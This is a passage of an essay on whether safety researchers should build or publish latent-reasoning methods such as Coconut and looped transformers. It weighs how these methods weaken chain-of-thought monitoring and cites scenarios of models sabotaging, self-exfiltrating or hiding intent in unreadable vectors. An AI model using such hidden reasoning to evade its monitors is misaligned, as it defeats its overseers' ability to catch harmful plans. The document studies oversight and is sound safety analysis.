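# Whether safety-minded researchers should avoid developing or publishing latent-reasoning methods

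## Latent reasoning, readable reasoning and the choice researchers face

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model carries out in its internal vectors (the long lists of numbers it computes with) without writing the steps as text. The reasoning models now in wide use write out much of their working on hard problems in a chain of thought (CoT) before they answer. People or automated monitors can read this text for signs of intended harm. Latent methods can save computation, but they leave less text to read. In the extreme case, which researchers call neuralese, vectors replace readable text in carrying the model's reasoning forward.

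Some researchers who could build latent reasoners are mainly concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Building such systems might teach them how to monitor one, but it might also hasten the arrival of powerful models that nobody can monitor. They have to decide whether to do the work and, if so, how much of it to publish. That decision depends partly on the method, because some latent methods replace more readable text than others.

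### What a chain of thought adds to a transformer

Nearly all frontier language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. A stack of layers processes these vectors in order. In each layer, attention combines information from earlier positions into each position's vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position, called the last hidden state, into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It samples one token, adds it to the text and runs the whole stack again to generate the next one.

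Within one pass, information can move up from layer to layer and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but not from a higher layer back down to a lower one. The number of layers therefore limits the model's serial depth, the number of consecutive steps it can take before it must write something. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the layer count of current frontier models at probably around 100. A problem that needs a longer sequence of steps, each depending on the one before, does not fit into a single pass.

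Writing out intermediate steps gets around the limit. The model feeds each sampled token back into its first layer, so the next pass can start from a result that the previous pass reached only at the last layer. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* gives the example of a model that has to find two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. It tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, then tries 3 and 7 and confirms both conditions. The failed attempt stays in the text, where later passes can use it and a person can follow it.

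A written token carries much less information than the hidden state that produces it. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose hidden state holds 5,280 numbers for each token and whose vocabulary has 65,536 entries. Choosing one entry conveys at most 16 bits, and the token carries nothing else from the final hidden state to the next pass. Later passes can still use the intermediate results of earlier ones through attention, but only layer by layer, so this does not lengthen the chain of steps. Much of the interest in latent reasoning comes from the idea that it is wasteful to pass on so little of the final state.

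### Coconut: vectors in place of written steps

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, December 2024) introduced the Coconut method, short for "chain of continuous thought". The work came from Meta and the University of California, San Diego, and remains a standard reference even though its models are now very old.

The change to the model is slight. Normally the last hidden state becomes a token, and the embedding of that token becomes the next input. Coconut skips both conversions and feeds the last hidden state straight back in as the next input embedding. If latent reasoning begins at position i, then by position t the model's input is

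[e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …, hₜ₋₁]

where e(x) is the embedding of an ordinary token and h is a hidden state. One special marker opens this latent mode and another closes it, after which the model goes back to producing text. In most of the experiments Hao and colleagues placed the opening marker directly after the question and fixed the number of latent steps in advance.

Training takes more care. Hao and colleagues began with questions and full written solutions, then trained the model in stages. At stage k they replaced the first k written steps with k × c vectors, where c is the number of vectors per deleted step, and by the last stage no written steps remained. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so training favours whatever vectors help it predict the rest of the solution, whether or not they encode the steps they replaced.

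They ran this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The two main tests of interest were GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they built themselves, in which the model must find a path through a web of statements of the form "every X is a Y". They used two vectors per step on GSM8K, six in all, and one per step on ProsQA.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | ProsQA accuracy | ProsQA tokens |
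|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written CoT | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Coconut's curriculum, no vectors | 21.6% | 2.3 | 95.5% | 8.2 |

On mathematics, Coconut scored almost nine points lower than written CoT while using about a third of the tokens. On the logic puzzles, it scored almost twenty points higher. Hao and colleagues attribute the higher puzzle score to a vector's ability to hold several candidate next steps at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. To check this, they made the model switch back to text after one or two latent steps and measured the probabilities it gave to different branches. In one puzzle, the most likely branch after the first step had a probability of 0.33, but after the second step the model gave a probability of 0.87 to a continuation of a different branch.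 They compare this to breadth-first search, which keeps many paths open and prunes them gradually.

But the model in the last row of the table, which went through the same staged deletion with no vectors replacing the deleted steps, still reached 95.5% on ProsQA. Most of the gain on the puzzles therefore seems to come from the training schedule, and search inside the vectors can explain only a small part of the score. On GSM8K, the vectors add about twelve points over the schedule alone. The schedule matters there too. When Hao and colleagues trained directly on the final stage, accuracy fell to 14.4%, below that of the model trained only on answers.

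Hao and colleagues could also partly read the vectors. When they decoded the first vector on a mathematics problem into tokens, it often corresponded to an intermediate value in the calculation. Later work has used somewhat larger models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies Coconut and CODI, a related method that trains a model to match its hidden states at certain steps to those of a teacher model that reasons in text. The largest model in that study has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is still tiny by frontier standards.

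### Recurrent depth: more computation behind each token

Geiping and colleagues took a different route. Their model still writes tokens in the ordinary way, but it can pass information through the same layers many times before it writes each one. This design goes by the names recurrent depth and looped transformer. It has three parts: a few first layers P, a core block R that repeats, and a few last layers C. To produce a token, the model

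1. runs the input text x through the first layers, giving e = P(x);
2. draws a random starting state s₀;
3. applies the core block r times, with sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i from 1 to r;
4. passes the final state sᵣ through the last layers to get probabilities for the next token.

The core block receives e and the state from the previous loop on every loop. Receiving e each time keeps the computation tied to the input and helps it settle towards a stable result from any starting state. Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random during training, with an average of about 32, so that whoever runs the model can choose a smaller or larger number.

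The effective depth follows from simple counting:

depth = first layers + (loops × core layers) + last layers

Their 3.5-billion-parameter model has 2 first layers, 4 core layers and 2 last layers, so it stores weights for only 8 layers. Looping the core layers 32 times gives it a depth of 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers, more than the estimate of around 100 for frontier models.

Most of the model's ability depends on the loops. On GSM8K, with eight worked examples in the prompt, the finished model got no problems right with one loop and 34.8% right with 32 loops when the answer's format was marked strictly (42.1% when it was marked more loosely). Easier tests need fewer loops, and eight were nearly enough on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage.

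Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin model that passed through the core only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the twin scored 1.8% on GSM8K and the looped model scored 9.0%. But the twin did far less computation per token, so the comparison doesn't show that looping beats spending the same computation on a larger ordinary model. Raschka reports a better-controlled test in SMELT, a September 2026 paper that held computation per token, total parameters and memory roughly equal. SMELT estimated that looped models need about 7 to 18% less training computation to predict equally well. The advantage is modest, but a developer with a very large training budget would have reason to want it.

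Looping is also now used outside academic prototypes. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026 that runs 22 layers twice, and ByteDance's Ouro, which runs 48 layers four times for an effective depth of 192. OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Kahn (2026), citing The Information, reports that part of it uses recurrent depth. About a week after the release, Raschka judged this design highly likely, though OpenAI had not then confirmed it.

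Coconut therefore leaves fewer written steps for a reader to check. A recurrent-depth model can still write a chain of thought, as the GSM8K test above allowed it to, but it does more hidden computation for each word. Designers can combine the two approaches, and Geiping and colleagues tried a version in which the final state for one token becomes the starting state for the next.

### Why long reasoning has had to pass through text

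The main statement of what latent reasoning puts at risk is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute, universities and independent groups. They argue that the most severe harms from AI systems, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require planning, which requires working memory to hold intermediate results. In a transformer, information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the tokens the model writes, so any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the text. Because the model first learned to predict human writing, it tends to use words as people do. They conclude that, for hard enough tasks, some of the reasoning will appear in the chain of thought,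 and by default people will be able to understand it.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to reason in text on hard tasks from its tendency to do so on easier ones. A model may write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, which can help a monitor, but training could remove that tendency. The need is more robust because it comes from the model's architecture.

Even so, the argument implies only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The harmful part could stay hidden while harmless-looking steps are written out. A model might also come to use words with private meanings. Some dangerous acts may take little reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI agents with high-stakes work. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge all of this and recommend CoT monitoring only as an addition to other safety methods.

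They also list ways in which developers could lose what monitorability there is (how well an observer can identify relevant properties of a model's behaviour from what the observer can see). Heavier reinforcement learning might let the text drift away from plain English. Training a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning might make the text less honest about how the model reached its answer. New architectures are another threat, for which they cite Coconut and the recurrent-depth model. Those methods bear directly on the step in the argument about layers and tokens, because they let information bypass the text.

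Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this step into mathematics. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a system can perform between one readable point and the next. For an ordinary transformer with L layers, vectors of size D and a text of T tokens, it grows as

L × (log T + log D)

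Longer reasoning raises this quantity only through the logarithm, because every new token counts as a readable point. If K latent vectors replace the written steps, as in Coconut, the expression becomes

K × L × (log T + log D)

and opaque depth now grows in direct proportion to how long the model reasons. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not work through the looped case, but the same reasoning suggests an answer. Looping multiplies the core layers within L by the number of loops and leaves the tokens in place as readable points. A looped model with a fixed, small number of loops may then have no more opaque depth than an ordinary model with many layers, while one that can loop without limit has no such ceiling.

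The measure shows how much hidden reasoning a model could do, but the model may not do that much. It also depends on a judgement about what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat Coconut's vectors as unreadable in their calculation, but note that people might be able to translate some of them into words.

Korbak and colleagues address their recommendations mainly to companies that build frontier models. They want developers to devise good tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany a model's release), and weigh the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. They say a developer considering an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought should ask whether to go ahead and, if it deploys the model, explain the decision in the system card. They do not ask for a ban, and they warn that firm commitments to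 preserve chain of thought in its present form could rule out better safety methods.

The paper poses questions for researchers, including how far various non-standard architectures reduce monitorability and whether hybrid designs could keep part of it. Answering them requires someone to build or obtain latent reasoners. The paper does not discuss whether safety researchers should be the ones to build them, or what they should publish if they do.

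### The options, and who holds them

A researcher's choice is wider than publishing or keeping quiet. Six courses are open in practice:

- Leave latent methods alone and work on something else.
- Build and study them privately, and keep the results inside the team.
- Share results with selected people, such as safety staff at AI companies or a government testing body.
- Publish after a delay, either a fixed period or until some event, for instance a company's release of a product that already uses the method.
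- Publish findings without recipes: what a latent reasoner did and how well a monitor coped with it, minus the details that would help others build a better one.
- Publish everything, including code, data and trained models.

Abstention means either not developing the methods or developing them and withholding the results. A team can also combine options, for example by building a model privately and publishing only a test for monitors. The order of these steps matters because a team can release a withheld result later but cannot take back one it has released.

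The founding papers were published openly. Hao and colleagues released their code. Geiping and colleagues released their training data, code and a selection of model checkpoints. They also described two failed training runs, what went wrong inside the model each time, and the changes that made the third run work. That account may be as useful as the code to anyone trying to repeat the work.

There are fewer examples of restraint, and they are smaller. *Reflections on Neuralese*, an essay for people working on AI safety, discusses how much more information a vector could carry than a token, and says that practical systems would fall short of the maximum for several reasons. Its writer declines to list them, citing a personal policy against pointing out ways to improve frontier models unless the safety benefit is worthwhile. According to Kahn, OpenAI has promised to describe Astra's architecture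 later. This delays disclosure, but a company also has commercial reasons to do that.

Publishing a measuring tool is another way to release findings without training recipes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a program that calculates an upper bound on opaque serial depth from a model's design. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), which first appeared on the blog of the safety non-profit Redwood Research, offers a more specific version of the same measure. Neither helps much with training a latent reasoner. Experimental results are harder to separate from recipes. The finding that Coconut's vectors add twelve points on GSM8K beyond the effect of its training schedule is a scientific observation, but a capabilities team could also use it to decide which component to work on.

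The consequences of each option depend on where the researcher works. At a university, publication is the normal product of research, and students need papers to get jobs, so keeping work private hurts careers. Academic teams also tend to work at small scale. Geiping and colleagues, most of them at institutes in Tübingen and at the University of Maryland, had computing time on a national laboratory's supercomputer for one large run. Such teams can show that a method works in principle, but they usually depend on others to test whether it works in frontier models. Some researchers also work in both academia and industry. The Coconut paper's first author, for example, did the work at Meta while affiliated with a university.

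Researchers at non-profits have more freedom to leave results unpublished, since their funders may care more about reducing risk than about the number of papers. But they have no frontier model of their own, so they can't decide whether one uses a method. Their influence depends on what they publish and whom they can persuade, so they would lose more of it by staying completely silent than an engineer at a large developer would.

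A safety researcher at an AI company who builds a better latent reasoner and never publishes it keeps it from rival companies and outside critics, but the employer still has it and may be one of the few organisations able to deploy it at scale. Withholding the paper therefore does little to protect monitorability unless the researcher also keeps the method from colleagues who train the company's models, which an employment contract may not allow. However, the researcher can argue against the architecture before the company adopts it, or press for the public explanation in the system card that Korbak and colleagues recommend.

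## The case for not developing or publishing latent-reasoning methods

Biddulph (2025) posted *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* on the forum LessWrong a little over a month after the Coconut paper appeared. He advised against using continuous thoughts at all and asked people at AI companies to argue against such methods wherever they could. The essay is mostly about what companies use, but Biddulph had also considered researching ways to make Coconut's vectors easier to interpret. He decided that he probably wouldn't, because the work might never be needed and a slightly more interpretable Coconut might tempt companies to try a method they would otherwise have left alone.

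A commenter on the essay, rotatingpaguro, first argued that people should lose hope of readable reasoning as quickly as possible, but said this came from fifteen minutes of vague thought. A few months later, the commenter had nearly reversed that view and proposed a simpler rule, that someone who is uncertain should at least not develop neuralese because of complicated arguments about collective decisions. Other critics stop short of asking researchers to abstain. *Gradient updates for alignment may not map onto model's reasoning*, for example, criticizes OpenAI's plan to pursue private latent reasoning and argues that it could raise long-term barriers to alignment.

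None of these writers sets out a full argument about developing and publishing. The rest of the case has to be reconstructed from general work on dangerous technologies, nearly all of it older than Coconut. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A readable chain of thought is one of the few working ways to see what a model intends before it acts.
2. Latent methods take away some or all of that text, and what they mainly offer in exchange is efficiency.
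3. The order in which technologies arrive affects how much harm they do, so monitors for hidden reasoning should come before the models that need them.
4. Nobody can take back a method after publishing it.
5. When many groups can each publish a method and each decides alone, the most optimistic group decides for all of them.

A researcher who cares about safety should therefore leave latent methods undeveloped, or keep the results private, at least until adequate monitors exist.

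### Giving up readable text for efficiency

The value of readable reasoning depends largely on Korbak and colleagues' argument that hard tasks force a transformer to do some of its reasoning in text. Biddulph adds that models that reason in English are easier to train, evaluate and debug, so a company might sensibly keep using text even if a latent method were somewhat cheaper to run. Coconut's mixed results gave companies little reason to switch.

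But Biddulph thinks latent reasoning might offer more than efficiency. Some thinking is hard to put into words, and he gives the example of a mathematician who spends minutes rotating a shape in their mind while looking for a proof. Human language might limit AI systems as hand-coded human knowledge limited earlier ones. If so, developers who stay with text would give up abilities as well as savings, and the pressure to switch would be much greater. The loss of oversight would be greater too, because the thoughts that gave a latent model its advantage would be the hardest to translate into words.

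Coconut needs written solutions for training, and Hao and colleagues hoped that later versions could do without them. Biddulph was glad of this dependence, because learning from human solutions might keep the vectors closer to human ways of reasoning. Researchers worried about safety would therefore have particular reason to withhold a technique that trained latent reasoners without any written steps.

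### Monitors before the models that need them

The claim about order comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. He conceded that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop people from developing it. But they can influence how fast it arrives and perhaps what arrives before it. In his example of nanotechnology, defensive systems should be in place before many independent powers can build the weapons, because a technology that many parties share is extremely hard to contain.

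Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into advice for funders, regulators and companies in *Differential technology development* (2022). They suggest considering the set of technologies that affect a risk, delaying or halting those that increase it, and advancing those that make the risky technology safer, defend against it or replace it. A peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, appeared in 2024. For latent reasoning, a tool that translated a model's vectors into words would make the technology safer. A safeguard that limited a model's actions regardless of its reasoning would defend against it, and a method of reasoning in text that used no more compute could replace it. On this view, researchers should work on all three before building better latent reasoners.

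The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if every important one arrives eventually. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, imagines that people had invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, sparing the New World massive pandemics. He also points out that the first technology to arrive often attracts the investment, sets the standard and shapes the rules for its successors. The same may hold for AI architectures. Biddulph suggests that governments could more easily pass laws favouring interpretable reasoning now than after companies have invested in latent methods and have a reason to lobby against such laws.

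How much safety a delay would buy depends on what else it delays. Suppose that models with hidden reasoning come into wide use at time L and that adequate monitors arrive at a later time M. The dangerous period lasts M − L. If abstention delays the models by a and the monitors by b, it becomes

(M + b) − (L + a) = (M − L) − (a − b)

Abstention shortens the period when latent reasoners lack working monitors only if it delays the reasoners more than the monitors. Someone who thinks researchers can develop monitors on ordinary models, or on latent ones already public, will expect the delay to monitors to be small. But if progress on monitors depends on new latent reasoners, abstention could delay both equally and leave the period just as long. The abstainers' argument about order therefore assumes that monitoring research doesn't depend heavily on new latent reasoners, which the general principle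 can't establish.

Sandbrink and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. Their approach requires people to foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and they conclude only that both are sometimes possible. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, is more doubtful that people can foresee these effects. A missile shield that looks defensive could make its owner readier to strike first. *Existential Risks* itself listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, because it might help against other dangers, and Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today. A latent reasoner built for testing monitors is just as hard to classify, since a company might also learn from it how to build a larger one. Nielsen recommends regular reassessment by independent people with varied views, which a researcher deciding alone cannot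 provide.

Delay may still be useful even though Coconut and the recurrent-depth model are already public. The first version of *Differential technology development* held that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. That is plausible for methods that replace text altogether, because the published demonstrations used very small models and much work may remain before such methods suit frontier models. It is less plausible for looping, which companies have already put into released models.

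### What publication would release

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, catalogued the ways in which true information can do harm. Several of his categories fit latent reasoning.

| Category | Source of the risk | Example from latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details | Training code, or the settings that rescued a failed run |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without details | Feeding the last hidden state back in as the next input |
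| Template hazard | An example for others to copy | A respected safety team that builds latent reasoners as a matter of routine |
| Competitiveness hazard | Information that strengthens a competitor | A company's method for cutting the cost of reasoning |
| Development hazard | General progress in a field | Better latent methods that leave every developer with less readable models |

Latent-reasoning methods most closely fit the category of development hazard. An ordinary company could cause harm by adopting such a method to save money, because it would then have less readable reasoning to monitor. The main worry with a pathogen's genetic sequence or a bomb design is that a malicious person will get hold of it, but keeping a latent-reasoning method away from criminals would hardly help, since the most likely users are established AI developers.

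A competitiveness hazard, by contrast, is a danger to the company that holds the information. A company that keeps its architecture from rivals may be protecting its market position, so its secrecy is not evidence that publication would harm anyone else.

Coconut's basic idea has been public since December 2024, so researchers who abstain can do little about the idea hazard. The details may still be worth withholding. In 2025, one commenter on Biddulph's essay had found no successful replication of Coconut, and another guessed that neuralese was an obvious idea that was hard to get working. If that guess is right, a developer would gain more from a reliable training procedure than from another statement of the idea.

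Removing the details from a paper doesn't remove all the risk, however. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can help others to repeat it. A report that a large latent reasoner had matched the best text-based models would tell every developer that the investment could pay off, even if the report explained nothing about the training. This weakens the compromise of publishing findings without recipes. A report that the advantage had disappeared at larger scale would carry much less risk and might even discourage imitation. (Drawing attention to an idea that is already public is a hazard of its own, but it bears more on public warnings than on recipes.)

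A release can't be undone, which is a good reason to pause before publishing but a weaker reason to stay silent for years. The delay hurts anyone building a monitor who could have used the result.

### How one optimistic group decides for everyone

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. They assumed that these people all want what is best for the world and differ only in their estimates of the action's value. If the action is harmful, a single person who overestimates its value can cause the harm. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

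In their model, an action has a true value V*, and each of N agents sees that value plus a random error. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. When V* is negative, each agent has some probability p of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one agent acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose ten groups each have the same latent-reasoning result, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each group has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. Then

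P = 1 − (1 − 0.10)^10 ≈ 0.65

Each group judges correctly 90% of the time, but there is a 65% chance that at least one of them publishes. To reduce that chance to 10%, each group would have to mistakenly decide to publish only about 1% of the time.

The 65% figure assumes that the groups err independently, but researchers who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten groups always erred together, the chance of publication would be 10%, so the real figure is probably between 10% and 65%.

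By the same formula, one group can do little alone. If one of the ten resolves never to publish, the probability falls only from 65% to 61%. The model also applies only to groups that ask whether publication would be good for the world. A laboratory that publishes everything will release the result whatever the other nine decide. The curse is therefore a stronger argument for a shared rule among safety researchers than for one group deciding alone not to publish, and it matters most for results that other laboratories would not soon find on their own.

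Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share their reasoning before deciding, demand a larger expected benefit, or defer to a group decision. In one version of the model, the true value of acting and the agents' errors in estimating it both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Two agents then do best if each acts only when it estimates the value at 0.54 or more, and with four agents the threshold rises to 1. On this model, a safety team that knows of three others with the same result should publish only if the expected benefit looks large.

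Biologists have made group decisions about risky research before. American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines for continuing. After two controversial studies that some people thought might aid bioweapons development, a group of journals agreed to screen risky papers and seek outside advice on them. A vote on latent reasoning would lean towards publication, however, if only those able to build a latent reasoner could take part, because researchers who had abstained from the work would have no say. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some people cannot take an action because they earlier judged it harmful and stopped building up the ability.

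The curse can also work in the opposite direction. When any one person can block an action, the most pessimistic person decides, so good actions happen too rarely. A researcher who abstains doesn't usually block anyone else. But a co-author who can veto a paper on monitoring, or a company with the only large latent reasoner available for study, may stop useful work by being too cautious. In such cases, under the principle of conformity, the cautious party should give way more often.

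Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly favour their principle. Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, for example, would probably have failed a vote among those with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues explain the record by suggesting that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, and that strong deference to authority may once have offset the curse. They add that modern science rewards originality and being first. Machine learning does too, so excessive restraint is unlikely to be the default across the field, though it could be within a small community of safety researchers who reinforce one another's caution.

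### Not building what one asks others not to build

Some researchers who abstain may care more about consistency than about estimated effects. A researcher who builds neuralese while asking companies to avoid it looks inconsistent, and companies may take the request less seriously. The commenter Rotatingpaguro described the general principle as a preference for doing what would make the world better if everyone did it. Rotatingpaguro at first doubted that this applied to a single AI technique, because the people willing to hold back from one are neither organised nor powerful enough for their restraint to matter, but later came closer to applying the principle by advising against developing neuralese.

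This argument from integrity applies even if one person's restraint barely changes the pace of research, as in the ten-group example. But how much it rules out depends on what the researcher asks of others. A researcher who wants nobody to develop latent reasoning can't consistently develop it, but one who asks companies not to deploy latent reasoners they can't monitor can consistently build a small one in a laboratory, much as a scientist who opposes biological weapons can handle a dangerous virus to make a vaccine. A researcher can likewise endorse Korbak and colleagues' requests to companies while building latent models to test monitorability. To be consistent, the researcher has to meet the same standard, by testing how readable the new model is and reporting the result openly.

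### Whether anyone can check a private claim of danger

When a researcher says that a result is too dangerous to publish, outsiders have to trust them, because they can't tell whether the result is dangerous, weak, wrong or commercially valuable. Bostrom warns in *Information Hazards* that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He cites Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives people status and power, and that openness is better than secrecy even for military strength, at least in peacetime.

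The objection about secrecy hardly applies to researchers who never develop the method. Bostrom points out that people can respond to an information hazard by investing less in discovering the information, which requires no secrecy. These researchers can fully explain their reasons, and anyone can dispute them.

The objection has more force against researchers who build a latent reasoner and withhold the results, because others cannot check their claims. They could ask outside reviewers to examine the claims in confidence, as the biology journals arranged to do. This would catch some exaggerated claims, but it requires reviewers who understand the method and have no stake in it. It also gives the information to a few more people, and Bostrom and colleagues note that sharing information may itself be the act in dispute. Outside review is a reasonable safeguard for an occasional result, but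 if a whole research programme relied on it, most of the field would be unable to correct the programme's mistakes.

The case for withholding doesn't apply to companies that have already put a latent-reasoning method into a product. Their users and outside testers need to know that the model's readable text now shows less of its reasoning. A company can disclose this and its test results without publishing the training recipe.

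### Leaving the field to people who care less

If careful researchers avoid latent-reasoning methods, less careful ones may develop them instead. *Existential Risks* raises the same problem for national bans, which may add little safety if less scrupulous countries go ahead. Wen (2024), in *differential technology development*, quotes a later paper by Bostrom that stresses who develops a technology, and in what context, as well as when. A safety-minded team might design a latent reasoner with monitoring in mind from the start, and others might copy the design.

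Sandberg's survey of past bans suggests that restraint will be hard to sustain. Bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap to develop in places that are hard to watch, when people have strong reasons to want it, and when many parties are involved. The United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the attempt largely failed because algorithms and code are easy to copy. Small latent-reasoning experiments are also easy to copy, since Hao and colleagues used GPT-2 and their code is public. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes large and expensive facilities that few organisations have, and Sandberg finds that bans work better under those conditions. Restraint is therefore more likely to work among frontier developers than across academic research.

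Abstainers have a good argument against publication. A careful team that publishes its method gives it to everyone, including those who will leave out the safeguards, and the team's good intentions have little influence on what others do with it. The worry about less careful developers may therefore justify building a latent reasoner privately, or joining a company to influence its design, but it gives little support to publishing a stronger method.

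Fear of a less scrupulous rival can also be mistaken. Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He later left the Manhattan Project, believing, as Bostrom and colleagues recount, that he had overestimated the German threat. Richard Feynman, another physicist on the project, still thought he had been right to join, but came to regret not reconsidering once it was clear that Germany had no bomb and could be beaten without one. A researcher who builds latent reasoners for fear that a rival will get there first should keep checking whether the rival is close.

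Bostrom's original concession about commercial technologies is harder for advocates of abstaining to answer. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss imperfect bans, since a front-door lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen suggests that public opposition has stopped or considerably delayed some kinds of nuclear technology, despite their commercial potential, by making them more expensive to develop. Partial restraint might similarly delay latent reasoning, but only while the savings from latent reasoning remain modest.

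Biddulph's own advice changes if restraint fails. He wrote that competition could make it hard to persuade companies to keep using text, and that if they all adopted continuous thought, safety researchers might as well try to interpret it. He added that people who already consider that outcome very likely should think more seriously about working on interpretability now. That advice already applies to recurrent depth. For methods that replace the chain of thought entirely, those who favor restraint can still argue that companies haven't switched and that safety researchers shouldn't make switching easier.

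## The case for developing and publishing latent-reasoning methods

The case for restraint depends on people being able to build monitors for hidden reasoning without building new latent reasoners. Those who favour open work can deny that this is possible. They can also argue that releasing open models warns the public about what companies may deploy, that developers listen to researchers who know a method first-hand, and that readable reasoning may not be worth protecting. Each of these claims could be false even if the others are true. They also support different actions, because some purposes require a published model, while a small private one is enough for others.

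### Testing a monitor takes a latent reasoner

A monitor for latent reasoning has to turn a model's vectors into a judgement, for example that the model is planning to deceive its user. Nobody can measure how often the monitor is right without a latent reasoner to run it on. The writer of *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* ran into this problem while trying to train an "oracle", a second model that answers questions in English about a latent reasoner's vectors. The project needed a latent reasoner that did well on a diverse range of tasks, and the writer could not find one. The best candidate was a one-billion-parameter model that used the CODI method to solve GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems. Scheming hardly makes sense in a sum about eggs or apples, so even a perfect oracle for this model would have shown little about catching bad intentions. (The oracle was far from perfect,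 and its readings were mostly coherent but wrong.)

Training data was a harder problem. To learn to describe vectors, an oracle needs examples of vectors with correct descriptions, but nobody can write those descriptions without already being able to read the vectors. Coconut's staged training suggests a way around this, because each group of vectors replaces a known written step that could serve as a rough label. But only someone with the model's training examples can get these labels, and the writer thought it fairly plausible that Meta would one day release a latent reasoner without them. Training details that would help a competitor may therefore also help someone trying to monitor the model.

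Some tests also require training models. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compared latent reasoners with control models trained on the same curriculum without recurrence. Patterns that earlier work had credited to latent reasoning also appeared in the controls, and even in untrained models. A team that can only query a company's finished product cannot train such controls, so it may mistake a regularity in the vectors for evidence of reasoning.

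Outsiders often can't do even that much with a private model. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the safety document for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, notes that OpenAI does not offer the public a mode in which Astra answers without a chain of thought. Outsiders therefore can't measure what the model can do in that mode. The UK AI Security Institute did test Astra, but it had limited time and could not complete its tests of how well monitoring works when the model acts as an agent.

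The need for test models justifies building latent reasoners, including small ones, and sharing them with others who work on monitors. Much useful work only requires researchers to release models that use known methods. A participant in a research sprint run by BlueDot, an AI safety course provider, could look inside Geiping and colleagues' recurrent-depth model because its weights are public. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) likewise uses published methods to compare how well monitors handle written and latent reasoning.

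Looped models are now fairly easy to obtain, but monitoring research still lacks a broadly capable model that reasons in vectors instead of text. In September 2026, *What is neuralese?* reported that no publicly available model was known to do so. If a safety team built one and published the method, it would help monitoring researchers, but it would also help companies that are considering whether to give up readable reasoning. The team could instead keep the method private and let selected researchers test monitors on the model, which would carry less risk but leave fewer people to catch mistakes.

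A monitor that works on a one-billion-parameter mathematics model may fail on a frontier model, so the most informative models for testing monitors are also the most dangerous to publish. But if monitors depend on such models, the argument that abstaining from latent-reasoning work gives researchers time to develop monitors is much weaker.

### Warning before a company deploys the method

Open papers on latent reasoning gave safety researchers time to prepare. Biddulph responded to Coconut within weeks, and Korbak and colleagues warned about such architectures in July 2025. When the press reported in September 2026 that Astra used recurrent depth, people on both sides of the resulting dispute had already signed that warning. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-authored the 2025 paper.

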